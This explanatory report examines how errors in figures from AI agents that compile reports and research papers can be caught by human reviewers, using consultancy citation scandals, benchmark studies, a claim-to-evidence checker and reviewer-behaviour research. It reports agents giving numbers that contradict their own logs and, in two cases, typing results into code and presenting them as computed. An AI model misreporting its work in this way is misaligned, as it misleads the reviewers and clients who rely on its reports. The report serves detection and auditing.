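# Making agent-compiled reports auditable by a tired human reviewer

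## What makes a figure auditable, and the ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, choosing at each step what to search for, open or write next. Agents are often used to compile reports, reading dozens or hundreds of documents and producing a few pages that include figures such as revenues, headcounts, survey percentages and test scores. Someone then has to approve the report before it goes to a client, a minister or a board, usually in far less time than it would take to read the documents. Whether that person catches a wrong number depends partly on their skill and alertness, and partly on the form in which the agent delivers its work, which is easier to change.

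A *figure* is a number together with what it measures, for whom, when and in what unit, as in "Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was $412 million". Any part of a figure, including the number, can be wrong. A *source* is a document, table or data file that the agent read and that a figure supposedly comes from.

### How an agent compiles a report

Most agents work in roughly the same way. The agent searches for documents and opens some of the results. Software converts each PDF or web page into plain text, which can flatten tables, separating numbers from their column headings. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent takes notes as it reads and works from them afterwards. On larger jobs, several copies of the model divide up the documents, and another copy merges their findings. Finally, the model writes the report. It produces "$412 million" the same way it produces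 the surrounding words, by generating likely text, and unless the designers have added a separate mechanism, nothing forces the number to match the note.

Each of these steps can make a figure wrong. A search can return last year's filing. The agent can read a number from the neighbouring column, or leave the words "excluding acquisitions" out of its notes. Merged notes can list the same company twice under two names. The model can fill a gap in the notes with a plausible number. On the finished page, these errors look like one another and like the correct figures around them. A reviewer could tell them apart by their *provenance*, the record of where each figure came from and what the agent did to it on the way, but plain prose doesn't include that record.

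### Auditability, accuracy and transparency

The less time and effort a reader needs to confirm or refute a figure, the more auditable it is. Auditability therefore depends on the reader as well as the page. For example, readers who don't know German will find it harder to check a footnote that cites a document written in German.

A figure can be correct and still be almost impossible to check. In 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references, examined a KPMG report on customer service. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* classes 12 of the report's 45 references as too vague or flawed to tell whether a source exists. One reads, in full, "Alza.cz. AI-enhanced Retail Logistics. 2025." The sentence that cites it may still be true. The report also cites only "KPMG research" for its claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment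 priority. GPTZero compared this with KPMG's own survey of chief executives from the same month, in which 71% called AI *a* top investment priority. It found the gap suspicious but allowed that there might be an explanation. There may well be one, since fewer people will put AI first than will put it among several priorities, but a reader can't confirm this from the words "KPMG research".

Transparency, meaning how much the agent discloses, is no substitute either. An agent can log every search it ran, page it opened and note it took, but for a report on 40 companies that log may run to thousands of lines. A reader who wants to know where one number came from has all the information but must spend time searching through it, unless something links the number to the right line.

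A figure without a reference is also harder to refute than to confirm. The reader can confirm it by finding one place in one source where everything matches, but can refute it only by looking through every source and finding it in none. A reference shortens the search, but often lets the reader refute only the reference. For instance, PwC's Middle East firm attributed a 73% statistic to PwC's survey of chief executives but cited an article on the technology site VentureBeat. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, in the instalment on PwC, points out that the article mentions neither the survey nor the percentage. This shows that the citation is wrong, but the 73% could still be in the survey.

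### Four kinds of wrong figure

A *fabricated figure* neither appears in the agent's sources nor follows from them, as when an agent reports 3,150 employees for a company whose filing contains no headcount. The definition is relative to what the agent read. Checking a report against its sources establishes only that the report is faithful to them, so an invention that is already in a source passes every check against that source. GPTZero suspects something similar happened at EY, whose Canadian firm cited a "Loyalty Economics Report" in a study of customer loyalty schemes. GPTZero says the cited report does not exist. According to Sherwood News, GPTZero traced the reference to another website that had apparently printed it earlier, and its chief executive, Edward Tian, calls such cases "secondhand hallucinations".

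A *misattributed figure* is a real number from the sources that the report attaches to the wrong entity, period, measure, run or document. The EY study seems to contain one too. As AB magazine describes it, the executive summary valued the world market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, with 30% to 50% of that, or US$60 billion to US$100 billion, unused. Later pages valued the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion. If the summary is right, the later pages attach the value of the whole market to the unused points. A reviewer who searched the sources for "200 billion" would find it and miss the error.

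A *wrongly derived figure* is a total, rate or conversion that the agent computed from sources using a faulty step or the wrong inputs. Suppose the agent computes a growth rate by dividing this year's revenue in dollars by last year's in euros. Both revenues are correct and appear in the filings, but the growth rate does not. A correctly computed rate would not appear there either, so the reviewer cannot detect the error by searching for the number and needs to see the inputs and the operation.

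A figure can also be right but have lost a condition. For example, a company writes that sales rose 12% at constant exchange rates, and the agent reports only that sales rose 12%. In the currency of the accounts, they may have risen 4%. This fault can be hard to distinguish from misattribution, because growth at constant exchange rates is arguably a measure of its own. A workable test is to put the missing words back. If that makes the sentence true, the figure has lost a condition, but if the number has to change or move elsewhere, the fault is one of the other three.

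### The example report

A single invented case will serve to compare output formats. An agent has read the annual filings of 40 companies for 2025 and compiled a report with 60 figures. The companies, the filings and the numbers are all made up. Fifty-seven of the figures are correct and three are wrong:

| Entry in the report | In the filings | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Orland Packaging kept 94% of its customers in 2025 | No customer retention rate in any of the 40 filings | Fabricated |
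| Castell Freight's revenue in 2025 was $412 million | $388 million for 2025; $412 million is in the column for 2024 | Misattributed |
| The nine freight companies employed 48,300 people at the end of 2025 | The nine headcounts add up to 43,100; the agent added the 5,200 employees of Brandt Lines twice, from two notes that named the company differently | Wrongly derived |

None of the three looks odd. The Castell entry does the most harm to a reader who knows the company, because it reports a fall in revenue as a flat year. The reviewer has ten minutes at the end of a working day, which is ten seconds per figure.

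Finding a filing, opening it and locating a table cell takes longer than ten seconds. If it takes two minutes, the reviewer can check five figures, and a random five have about a 23% chance of including at least one of the three wrong ones. If a better format cuts the time to 20 seconds, the reviewer can check 30 figures. The chance of checking at least one wrong figure then rises to about 88%, though the chance of checking all three is still only about 12%. These estimates are generous because they assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong figure on looking it up, and that every lookup takes the same time. The second assumption is badly wrong for the retention rate at Orland, because without a reference the reviewer has to search through forty filings.

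### Consultancy reports exposed in 2025 and 2026

Reports with faults like these have reached paying clients and the public under well-known names. The four cases described below come with two cautions. Most of the proven errors are in references and descriptions, and only a few are in figures. Also, three of the cases were found by GPTZero, which sells detection software and was looking for such faults. According to Sherwood News, it ran more than 3,000 consulting PDFs through its software, had people check the results, and presented the EY study as among the most egregious. Cases collected this way prove that such reports are released, but they don't show how many.

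In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page staffing plan for its health service, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. That November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified, without relying on GPTZero, at least four citations of papers that do not exist or appear not to. The Independent checked the citations partly by asking the supposed authors. Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, replied that her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study that Deloitte credited to it, and had never had the financial data to do one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, another supposed author, said that the paper under her name did not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six alleged co-authors. A third citation had a working link to a real journal's website, but the link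 opened an article about something else. The journal's owner later confirmed that the journal had never published the cited paper.

Deloitte said that AI had not written the report but had "selectively" supported a small number of research citations, which the firm would correct, and that it stood by its recommendations (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). A Health Department spokesperson confirmed that the firm had acknowledged the citations were wrong (Global News, *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*). This was Deloitte's second such episode in two months. The first involved a $290,000 study for the Australian government that cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had to refund part of the fee and disclosed in a revised version that it had used a generative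 AI system (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*).

Deloitte also maintained that the Canadian corrections "do not impact the report findings". That is hard to accept as it stands, because the plan cited a nonexistent study attributed to MacLeod for the claim that retention incentives save money in the medium and long term. The claim may be true, but readers have no evidence to check, and replacing the footnote helps only if the new source contains the finding.

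KPMG faced similar scrutiny in June 2026 over *Total Experience*, its October 2025 report on how organisations around the world use AI agents. GPTZero could not resolve 12 of the report's references. It found that another 28 had altered titles or other false components and that five were accurate. It then checked whether the sources it could match supported the sentences that cited them. It judged that 12 did, seven did in part and 14 did not.

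The two sets of labels do not match, so checking that references exist will miss some false claims. KPMG got the title and date wrong in a reference about an Australian home-energy product, but the source supported the text. Its reference for the Swiss bank UBS led to a real magazine article with the right title, but the article described no AI agents of the kind KPMG attributed to the bank. At least one entry contained the Castell error, a real number from the wrong year. Its user numbers for Doctolib, a medical booking service, seemed to date from 2022.

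The Financial Times asked the organisations concerned about several of the claims, and their replies are better evidence than GPTZero's reading. In the version republished as Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, UBS called the passage about itself "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways called theirs "not accurate", and Transport for London called theirs "misleading". A spokesperson for the health service in Greater Manchester said that KPMG's account of AI agents triaging patients did not really align with the press release behind it, which was about a tool for lung cancer. KPMG took the report off its websites while it investigated, and said that it expects its people to validate content and verify sources. It did not say that AI had caused the errors. GPTZero inferred this from how consistently the references paraphrase their titles.

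According to the International Accounting Bulletin, GPTZero published its findings on four PwC Middle East reports in July 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. One report promotes a method called Citizen Pulse for gauging public opinion, and states that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. GPTZero found no support for this in the cited pages, two of which were the front pages of government portals. It did find traces of surveys with the same name in Australia between 2018 and 2023, and acknowledges that the claims might hold if PwC was using the term more loosely. Only four references across the four reports met its definition of an AI-invented citation. Another link had a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, which is decent evidence about the link but weaker evidence about the sentence it supports.

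Another of the PwC reports has the clearest numerical error in any of these cases. It says China has 13 million charging points for electric vehicles and cites the International Energy Agency, whose 2025 outlook lists 3.58 million public ones. GPTZero found 13 million in the agency's data as a count of electric cars and says an AI tool confused the two. That would make it a misattributed figure. But GPTZero does not consider whether the 13 million might include private charging points, in which case PwC's figure has lost a condition and needs a different correction. A reviewer can use the cited source to refute the figure as printed in about a minute, but finding out what went wrong takes much longer.

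MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* mentions earlier findings of similar issues at the other three Big Four accounting firms, KPMG, EY and Deloitte.

In November 2026 Accenture faced similar findings and denied that AI was to blame. Its African arm and IE University in Spain had produced a report on AI in agriculture, and GPTZero flagged 15 of the report's 89 citations. According to one passage, AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%, but GPTZero objected that the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. Accenture told the Financial Times that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucination. It promised a corrected edition but declined to explain how it had reached that conclusion. GPTZero admits that its tools cannot definitively prove the use of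 a language model, so the cause remains in dispute. This makes little difference to a reviewer, who needs to check the figure in the same way whether a person or an AI made the error.

Coverage of the Accenture case also misreported a figure. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) places all 31 in a single report, but the article attributes 15 to the agriculture report and 16 to two papers by Accenture researchers that were not official publications of the firm. The article also warns against calling the 31 fake, because GPTZero's definition includes real publications cited with a wrong title, date or author.

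## Misattributed figures and how to trace a number to its origin

The consultancy cases don't show whether AI agents mostly invent figures or mostly take real ones from the wrong place, because outsiders could not see the working files behind the reports. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 research papers written by AI agents, each with the folder of results the agent had produced along the way. Most of the unsupported numbers in the papers were in those folders, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run (one execution of an experiment). A reviewer's quickest check is to search the sources for the number, but that misses these errors because the number is there.

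### Real numbers in the wrong place

The papers come from a benchmark for comparing AI systems, described by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, running experiments on a computer and submitting a paper with its code, logs and result files. A language model judged every submission four times and failed 114 of the 135 on integrity. In 85 of these, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into its code and presented as computed.

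Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed the judge's 540 verdicts by criterion. The papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code, 38% of the checks on whether numbers traced to recorded results, and only 1% of the checks for typed-in values. In one typical failure, the agent reported 400 rounds of training, but its logs recorded 320.

Such verdicts don't show where a wrong number came from, so the team labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They judged 158 traceable, meaning that a result file contained that value for the quantity in the sentence. Another 45 were not results, mostly settings such as thresholds. Of the 53 unsupported numbers that remained, 47 (89%) were misattributed, meaning that they had the wrong source, and six appeared in no file. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the team's software had traced, and weighting it to match the papers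 as a whole lowers the misattributed share to 81%.

The misattributed numbers fell into a few patterns:

| Pattern | What the agent reported | Where the value was |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | 0.045 as the error of the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | 0.9992 as the score of the proposed method | The score of the baseline run |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean over three repeat runs | The result of a single run |
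| Wrong condition | 0.144 as the error of a control | 0.1437, for a different arm of the experiment |
| Unrelated line | 1.57 as a multiplier for the number of operations | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

The labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and chose the same label for 94% of them. The first annotator was less consistent over time. When relabelling 20 earlier numbers, they changed the label for a quarter of them, always towards "wrong source". Both annotators belonged to the research team, and 53 unsupported numbers from one benchmark are too few to estimate the proportion precisely.

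Some of the six missing numbers are quoted from earlier literature, some look like quantities that the agent calculated while writing and never saved, and some have no visible origin. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not call the six fabricated. A failed search can't prove fabrication, because the figure may still follow from something in the sources. The reviewer can be more certain when the source contains the right value, because it shows that the figure is wrong however the model produced it. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, a model gave a company's 2025 revenue as $2,949 million, but the annual filing listed $2,977 million and had nothing beginning "2,94" in the relevant part.

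### Presence and provenance

Finding a number somewhere in the sources does not show where the report got it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a rule that accepts any number found in the agent's result files, allowing for rounding. The rule accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers. After weighting, it accepted 95% of them in the first group of papers and 87% in a second group that the team had set aside for testing. The team also took numbers from the papers and made them wrong by changing each by seven units in the last decimal place. About 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An agent's folder can hold thousands of results, so a short number will often be among them by chance.

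That last result also weakens the 81% finding, because an invented number would usually match something in the files too, and an annotator following the rules would then label it "wrong source". The multiplier of 1.57 may be such a case, since an agent would have no obvious reason to copy it from a timing line. Most of the other examples look too closely related to be coincidences, and the team found only a few matches with unrelated lines. Still, the 81% measures how often an unsupported number appears in the files, and may overstate how often the agent copied it from the wrong place.

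Some products already show users a presence check. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system from the Australian research agency CSIRO that extracts data from scientific papers into a table for researchers to correct. It compares each table cell with the paper's text by fuzzy string matching, which scores how similar two strings are, and displays the strength of the match. A weak match is a useful warning that the model may have invented the value, though it may only have reworded or converted it. A strong match shows only that the string, or something close to it, is in the paper. If a paper lists the melting points of 30 alloys, all 30 will match strongly even if the table assigns them to the wrong alloys.

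Fuzzy matching also works better for words than for numbers. "Aluminium" and "aluminum" differ by one letter and mean the same thing, but 412 and 512 are different values even though only one digit changes. SCILIRE partly makes up for this by retrieving the three most relevant paragraphs and bolding the shared words, so the user can judge the context. Bölücü and colleagues measured how accurately the system fills in tables, but don't report the accuracy of the match signal.

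### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a number's context in the paper fits its context in the files. It uses no language model, so the same input always gives the same result, and a reader can inspect the entry each result is based on.

The program first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and evaluates those with at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, because most are counts or years. It stores each number with the surrounding 160 characters of prose or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. It then lists the numbers in the agent's result files, each with its file name and its label or line. Only machine-written result files count as evidence, not the agent's notes, drafts or code, because a number in those may not have come from an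 experiment.

An entry in the files is a value match if it rounds to the number in the paper. For a number with *d* decimal places, the two may differ by at most ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. For percentages, the program also tries the entry multiplied by 100, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%. It then ignores matches in bulk data, such as very long lists, because reported results rarely come from there.

**Context overlap.** For each remaining match, the program compares the set of words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the set of words around the entry, *E*:

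score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words that both contexts contain. The denominator grows with the number of different words across both contexts, so a long, general context doesn't score well just because it contains a little of everything. Suppose *C* has nine words, *E* has five, and they share three. Together they contain 11 different words, so the score is 3 / (√11 × √9), or about 0.30. The program takes the highest score among the matches and requires it to be at least 0.12.

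**Decoys.** A good score can still be luck if a file contains hundreds of similar numbers under similar labels. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, copies of the claim in which only the number is different. It shifts the last decimal place by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in each direction, so the decoys for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high as the real number) / (1 + number of decoys)

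and requires *p* to be no more than 0.1. If the real number beats all ten decoys, *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. One tie raises it to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails.

A number is *certified* if it passes both tests, *unattributed* if it has a match but fails either test, and *untraced* if it has no match outside bulk data.

Two numbers from the labelled papers show the difference this makes. The first came from an agent's report that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one had the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". That entry scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certified the number. The second was a result of 0.1000 that an agent reported for one of its models. A plain search would have accepted it, since 24 entries matched. But the best match was a setting in a configuration file, which scored 0.11, and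 the program left the number unattributed. The annotators agreed with both decisions, labelling the first number traceable and the second "wrong source". The second decision was close, though, because one more shared word would probably have raised the score past 0.12.

### What the checker certifies and what it misses

The team fixed both thresholds before labelling any numbers, so the labels are a fair test. The checker certified 85 of the labelled results, and annotators judged 78 of those (92%) traceable. In the held-out papers, they judged 27 of 29 traceable.

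In exchange, the checker leaves most of a paper's results unsettled, certifying only about 23% of them and about a third of those that are traceable. Annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in the held-out papers and 72% in the earlier ones, so a reviewer who read "not certified" as "wrong" would be mistaken more often than not.

The team examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. For 18 of them, another entry, often a line in a log, scored higher than the right one. Another 13 fell just short of 0.12, typically because the sentence reported several numbers at once and the extra words lowered the overlap. For the remaining six, neighbouring decoys matched equally well. An agent could prevent many of these misses by giving results descriptive labels and reporting fewer per sentence.

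The overlap score helps most against misattribution. Adding it to the value match raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoy test brought no further gain on the labelled numbers, and cut the share of traceable numbers that the checker found from 60% to 49%. On deliberately altered numbers, however, the decoy test reduced false certifications from 19% to 1.3%. Someone worried only about misattribution could reasonably leave it out, but it is the better protection against numbers an agent has made up.

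A language model can do the same job with less machinery. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 what the annotators had seen, namely the labelling guide, the number in context and the three best-matching entries. They compared the methods on 129 results that had played no part in tuning, 94 of them traceable:

| Method | Accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
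| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

Across all the labelled papers, the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. About 89% of the numbers the model accepts are still right, the same as for the checker, because it also accepts nearly all the good ones. All 19 of its mistakes were misattributed numbers. It rejected every number that was missing from the files but accepted 40% of those that were present in the wrong place. The two methods work best together. Numbers that both accepted were almost always traceable, and those that only the model accepted were traceable 80% of the time, which is enough to help decide what a person should read first.

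The team also ran the checker on the 99 papers it could process. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra (based on just four papers), 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The benchmark's judge had rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge, which had two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers, looked mainly at headline results, which Opus reported correctly. They haven't confirmed this, but a reviewer who checks only a report's headline figures could also miss problems with its other numbers.

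The reviewer has to reconstruct a link between the number and its source that the agent could have recorded when it wrote the number. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose that agents link each claim to its evidence as they work. If an agent then wrote that a method had improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and the log showed a smaller gain, a reviewer could list the contradicted claims without reading the whole log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that the proposal describes a checker for this but doesn't build one. Agents would also have to keep the links when they pass notes to one another.

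### From experiment logs to company filings

Experiment logs are an easy case because a label such as "half_chain_entropy_bits" is right next to the value and contains most of what the checker needs. In a company filing, the number 412 may have "Revenue" to its left, "2024" at the top of the column and "in millions" above the table, and the company's name may be on another page. The checker ignores text written for people, so it would need rebuilding before it could use a filing.

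Agents misattribute figures too. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 540 questions about filings with the US financial regulator and checked each number in the answers in two ways. The value check tests whether the digits match the cited source. The binding check tests whether the number refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the answer gives. Numbers that passed the value check but failed the binding check, which the team calls "right number, wrong account", made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing numbers. Some of these were correct calculations on the wrong inputs, which this report classes as wrongly derived rather than misattributed. Without them the range is 54% to 72%, so misattribution is still the largest group.

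The individual errors would be easy to miss. When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held, GPT-6 Astra gave 256, which was the holding of one member firm. The group held 2,854,645. Claude Opus 5.5 gave ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4,892 million, but that row covered only *long-term* debt due within a year. The total, $4,955 million, was in the next row. The same model also treated a JPMorgan table as if it were in thousands and reported $542 as $0.54 million.

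How often numbers are misattributed depends heavily on the question. In ordinary financial statements, wrong-account errors affected between 0.7% and 5.4% of the numbers that Zhu and colleagues could score. For the combined holdings of an investment group, fewer than half of the numbers passed the binding check, though this result comes from only nine groups. A financial analyst's review suggests that about a fifth of the numbers that the scoring program failed on this check were correct. A report on annual revenues should therefore contain fewer misattributions than one on group holdings, but those it contains will look just as plausible.

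Comparing words is a weak defence against such errors, because the right and wrong entries may differ by a single word. *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of agents that look up financial data, found that the most frequent error was confusing periods, such as mistaking the first calendar quarter for a company's first fiscal quarter. Another was giving total revenue instead of net revenue. Sometimes the page omits the information needed to interpret a number. For example, US investment managers reported the value of their holdings in thousands of dollars until January 2023 and in dollars after that, so a reader has to know the rule.

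Requiring more of the right words to appear on the same page doesn't solve this either. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, searched 1,406 pages of bank annual reports for 18 figures. The search ranked the right page first for 13 of them, and the result was still 13 after they added a test for whether the value, period and unit all occurred on the page. A page of bank accounts can easily contain the right year and unit alongside a number that measures something else. Huang and colleagues conclude that a reference to a figure should record its page, table, row, column, period and unit.

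Part of this record already exists for some filings. US companies tag the numbers in their main financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL, and each tag identifies the concept, company, period and unit. These tags are closer to the labels in a result file than anything a reader sees on the page. Zhu and colleagues used them to prepare correct answers, but did not test whether agents would make fewer errors if they could see the tags. Many other tables, including those on executives' deferred pay, are not tagged.

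### The three errors in the example report

The original checker would skip two of the three wrong figures in the example report, $412 million and 48,300 employees, because they are whole numbers. Someone could adapt it to check whole numbers and to treat each table cell in the 40 filings as evidence, with the company's name and the row and column headings as context.

The misattributed revenue figure for Castell Freight would then pass. The context of the claim is "Castell", "Freight", "revenue", "2025" and "million". In Castell's filing, 412 appears with the same words, except that the year is 2024. The two contexts share four words out of six different ones, which gives a score of 4 / (√6 × √5), or 0.73, far above the threshold. The decoys run from 402 to 422 and probably match nothing comparable, so the program certifies a wrong figure. The formula treats the year as just one of five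 words. A checker for filings has to compare the period as a separate field and reject any mismatch, as Zhu and colleagues do in their binding check. A human reviewer can get the same protection by searching for the label, in this case Castell's revenue for 2025, which leads to $388 million. Searching for "412" instead would seem to confirm the claim.

The fabricated retention rate of 94% at Orland Packaging may well match a number in another company's filing, since one of the other 39 companies could have delivered 94% of its orders on time. The claim and the filing's sentence would share few words, so the program would probably leave the figure unattributed, or untraced if no filing contains a 94. A correct figure could get either verdict. If Orland's filing reported that the company lost 6% of its customers during the year, it would support a retention rate of 94% without containing the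 number. The reviewer therefore has to read the parts of Orland's filing about customers before calling the rate fabricated.

Tracing the freight companies' total headcount to a source doesn't help, because neither the wrong total of 48,300 nor the right one of 43,100 appears in any filing. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) checks derived figures by working out which formula a claim implies, fetching the inputs from table cells and recalculating the result, with a tolerance of 0.5% for rounding. The paper tests this on answers from older models, in which 28% of calculated figures were wrong, a higher rate than for any other kind of figure. Recalculating from the nine filings would give 43,100, and the reported total is 12% higher. Recalculating from the agent's notes would miss the error, because the agent added correctly but its notes contained ten headcounts for nine companies.

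## What a hurried or tired reviewer checks

Reviewers can catch the three errors in the example report only by checking the filings, and they can miss them in different ways. For example, the report gives Castell Freight's revenue as $412 million instead of $388 million. One reviewer never opens the filing. Another checks ten other figures, finds nothing wrong and stops. A third sees the $388 million but assumes the agent had a good reason for using a different number. A fourth has the right table open but is too tired to notice the discrepancy. All four let the error through, but they need different remedies. A link to the filing could help the first reviewer but not the third, who has already seen the correct figure.

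Experimenters usually measure the *detection rate*, which is the share of wrong figures that a reviewer marks as wrong, and count *false rejections*, which are correct figures that a reviewer marks as wrong. Many also write about *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong AI output. The term applies whatever the reason for accepting it, so it fits all four of Castell's reviewers.

### Not looking

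People say they check AI output more often than records of their behaviour suggest. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, which could mean as rarely as once a month.

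Browsing records look very different. Google shows a short AI-written summary with links to its sources, called an "AI Overview", above the results of some searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025. They clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits to pages with an overview, and ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% for pages without one. The 1% is approximate because the team collected the result pages in April and counted only the first three links in each overview. Someone looking up an actor's age also has much less reason to check sources than someone approving a report.

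In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (April 2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of each answer. This gave the students a reason to check references, though the instructions didn't mention them. The researchers recorded how often students hovered over a reference, which often opens a preview, and how often they clicked on one. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references had scored poorly for accuracy.

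Twelve students is a small sample, and mouse movements don't capture everything a person reads. Students might also have answered from memory some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn. A reviewer is unlikely to know a freight company's revenue, so may click more often. There is some evidence that people look more when an answer is wrong. In one condition of an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants clicked links on only about 20% of trials when the AI was wrong and 12% when it was right.

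A click also doesn't prove that someone is checking. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of more than 250,000 queries to two tools that search and summarise research, in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*. People engaged more with the supporting citations as they gained experience. But the researchers treat clicks on papers as a sign of satisfaction, because users who click are more likely to return. Many users who click probably just want to read the paper.

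Scientists who review papers for conferences are a closer match for someone approving a report, because judging the document is their job and they have little time for it. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 such reviewers and surveyed another 203. The interviewees gave citation checking low priority. They looked at the few citations that mattered most to the paper's argument, and some considered the rest the author's responsibility. In the survey, the most common obstacles were lack of time (88%), difficulty finding the exact statement in the source (63%) and mental effort (47%). Asked what tools they would like, reviewers most often requested help finding the supporting passage. Fewer than one in twenty of the people invited took part, so the respondents may care more about citations than most reviewers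 do.

The survey also asked about seven types of citation. Reviewers rated citations for methods and for comparison data as more important than citations for background, and said they checked them more thoroughly. They also rated citations for other data as more important than background, but said they checked them no more thoroughly. Many figures in a compiled report are of this last kind. Orland Packaging's retention rate, for example, is there to inform the reader, and nothing else in the report depends on it.

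Clearer instructions might lead reviewers to check more citations. Reviewers who were more aware of their conference's guidelines reported checking more, though this may be because more conscientious people both learn the guidelines and check citations. Of the 188 reviewers who consult such guidelines, only 14 had seen detailed instructions on checking citations.

### Looking and stopping early

Reviewers who do check claims can stop too soon. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about the film industry, the data behind it and a browser extension for comparing the two. The extension offered an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table that users could sort and filter, and a tool for building charts. Of the six test claims the team wrote into the article, three were true, two were misleading and one was impossible to settle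 from the data. Participants had 30 minutes and chose what to check.

They were right in 42 of 45 verdicts on the true claims, but in only 15 of 29 on the misleading ones. Their average confidence across all verdicts was 6.35 out of 7. The two people who checked the fewest claims, four each, judged all of them true and rated their confidence 7 out of 7.

Ten participants treated a chart that clearly supported or contradicted the claim as decisive, and ten waited for several tools to agree. Both rules are sensible, but they can fail when a number is right and the sentence around it is wrong. Most of the misjudgements concerned one such claim, which correctly stated that dramas have the highest average rating but then concluded that audiences universally prefer serious stories. A chart of average ratings confirms only the first part. Searching Castell's filing for "412" fails in much the same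 way.

Nguyen-Truong and colleagues report that the participants spent an average of 33.6 seconds on each verdict. That probably covers only the final step, because the average session lasted 24 minutes and produced six verdicts, or one every four minutes. Some of that time went to reading the article and thinking aloud for the researchers. Still, at four minutes per figure, the reviewer of the example report would check two or three of the 60.

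Stopping early also depends on how often there is something to find. Psychologists have studied this mostly in *visual search*, in which people look at a series of images and decide whether each contains a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In Jeremy Wolfe's original experiment, a simulated baggage check, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, as recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). The effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and training doesn't remove it, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

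Wolfe's explanation has two parts. People who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner, and they also want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates this reluctance from the ability to tell targets from other things. Let *H* be the detection rate and *F* the share of correct figures that a reviewer falsely rejects. Then

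sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

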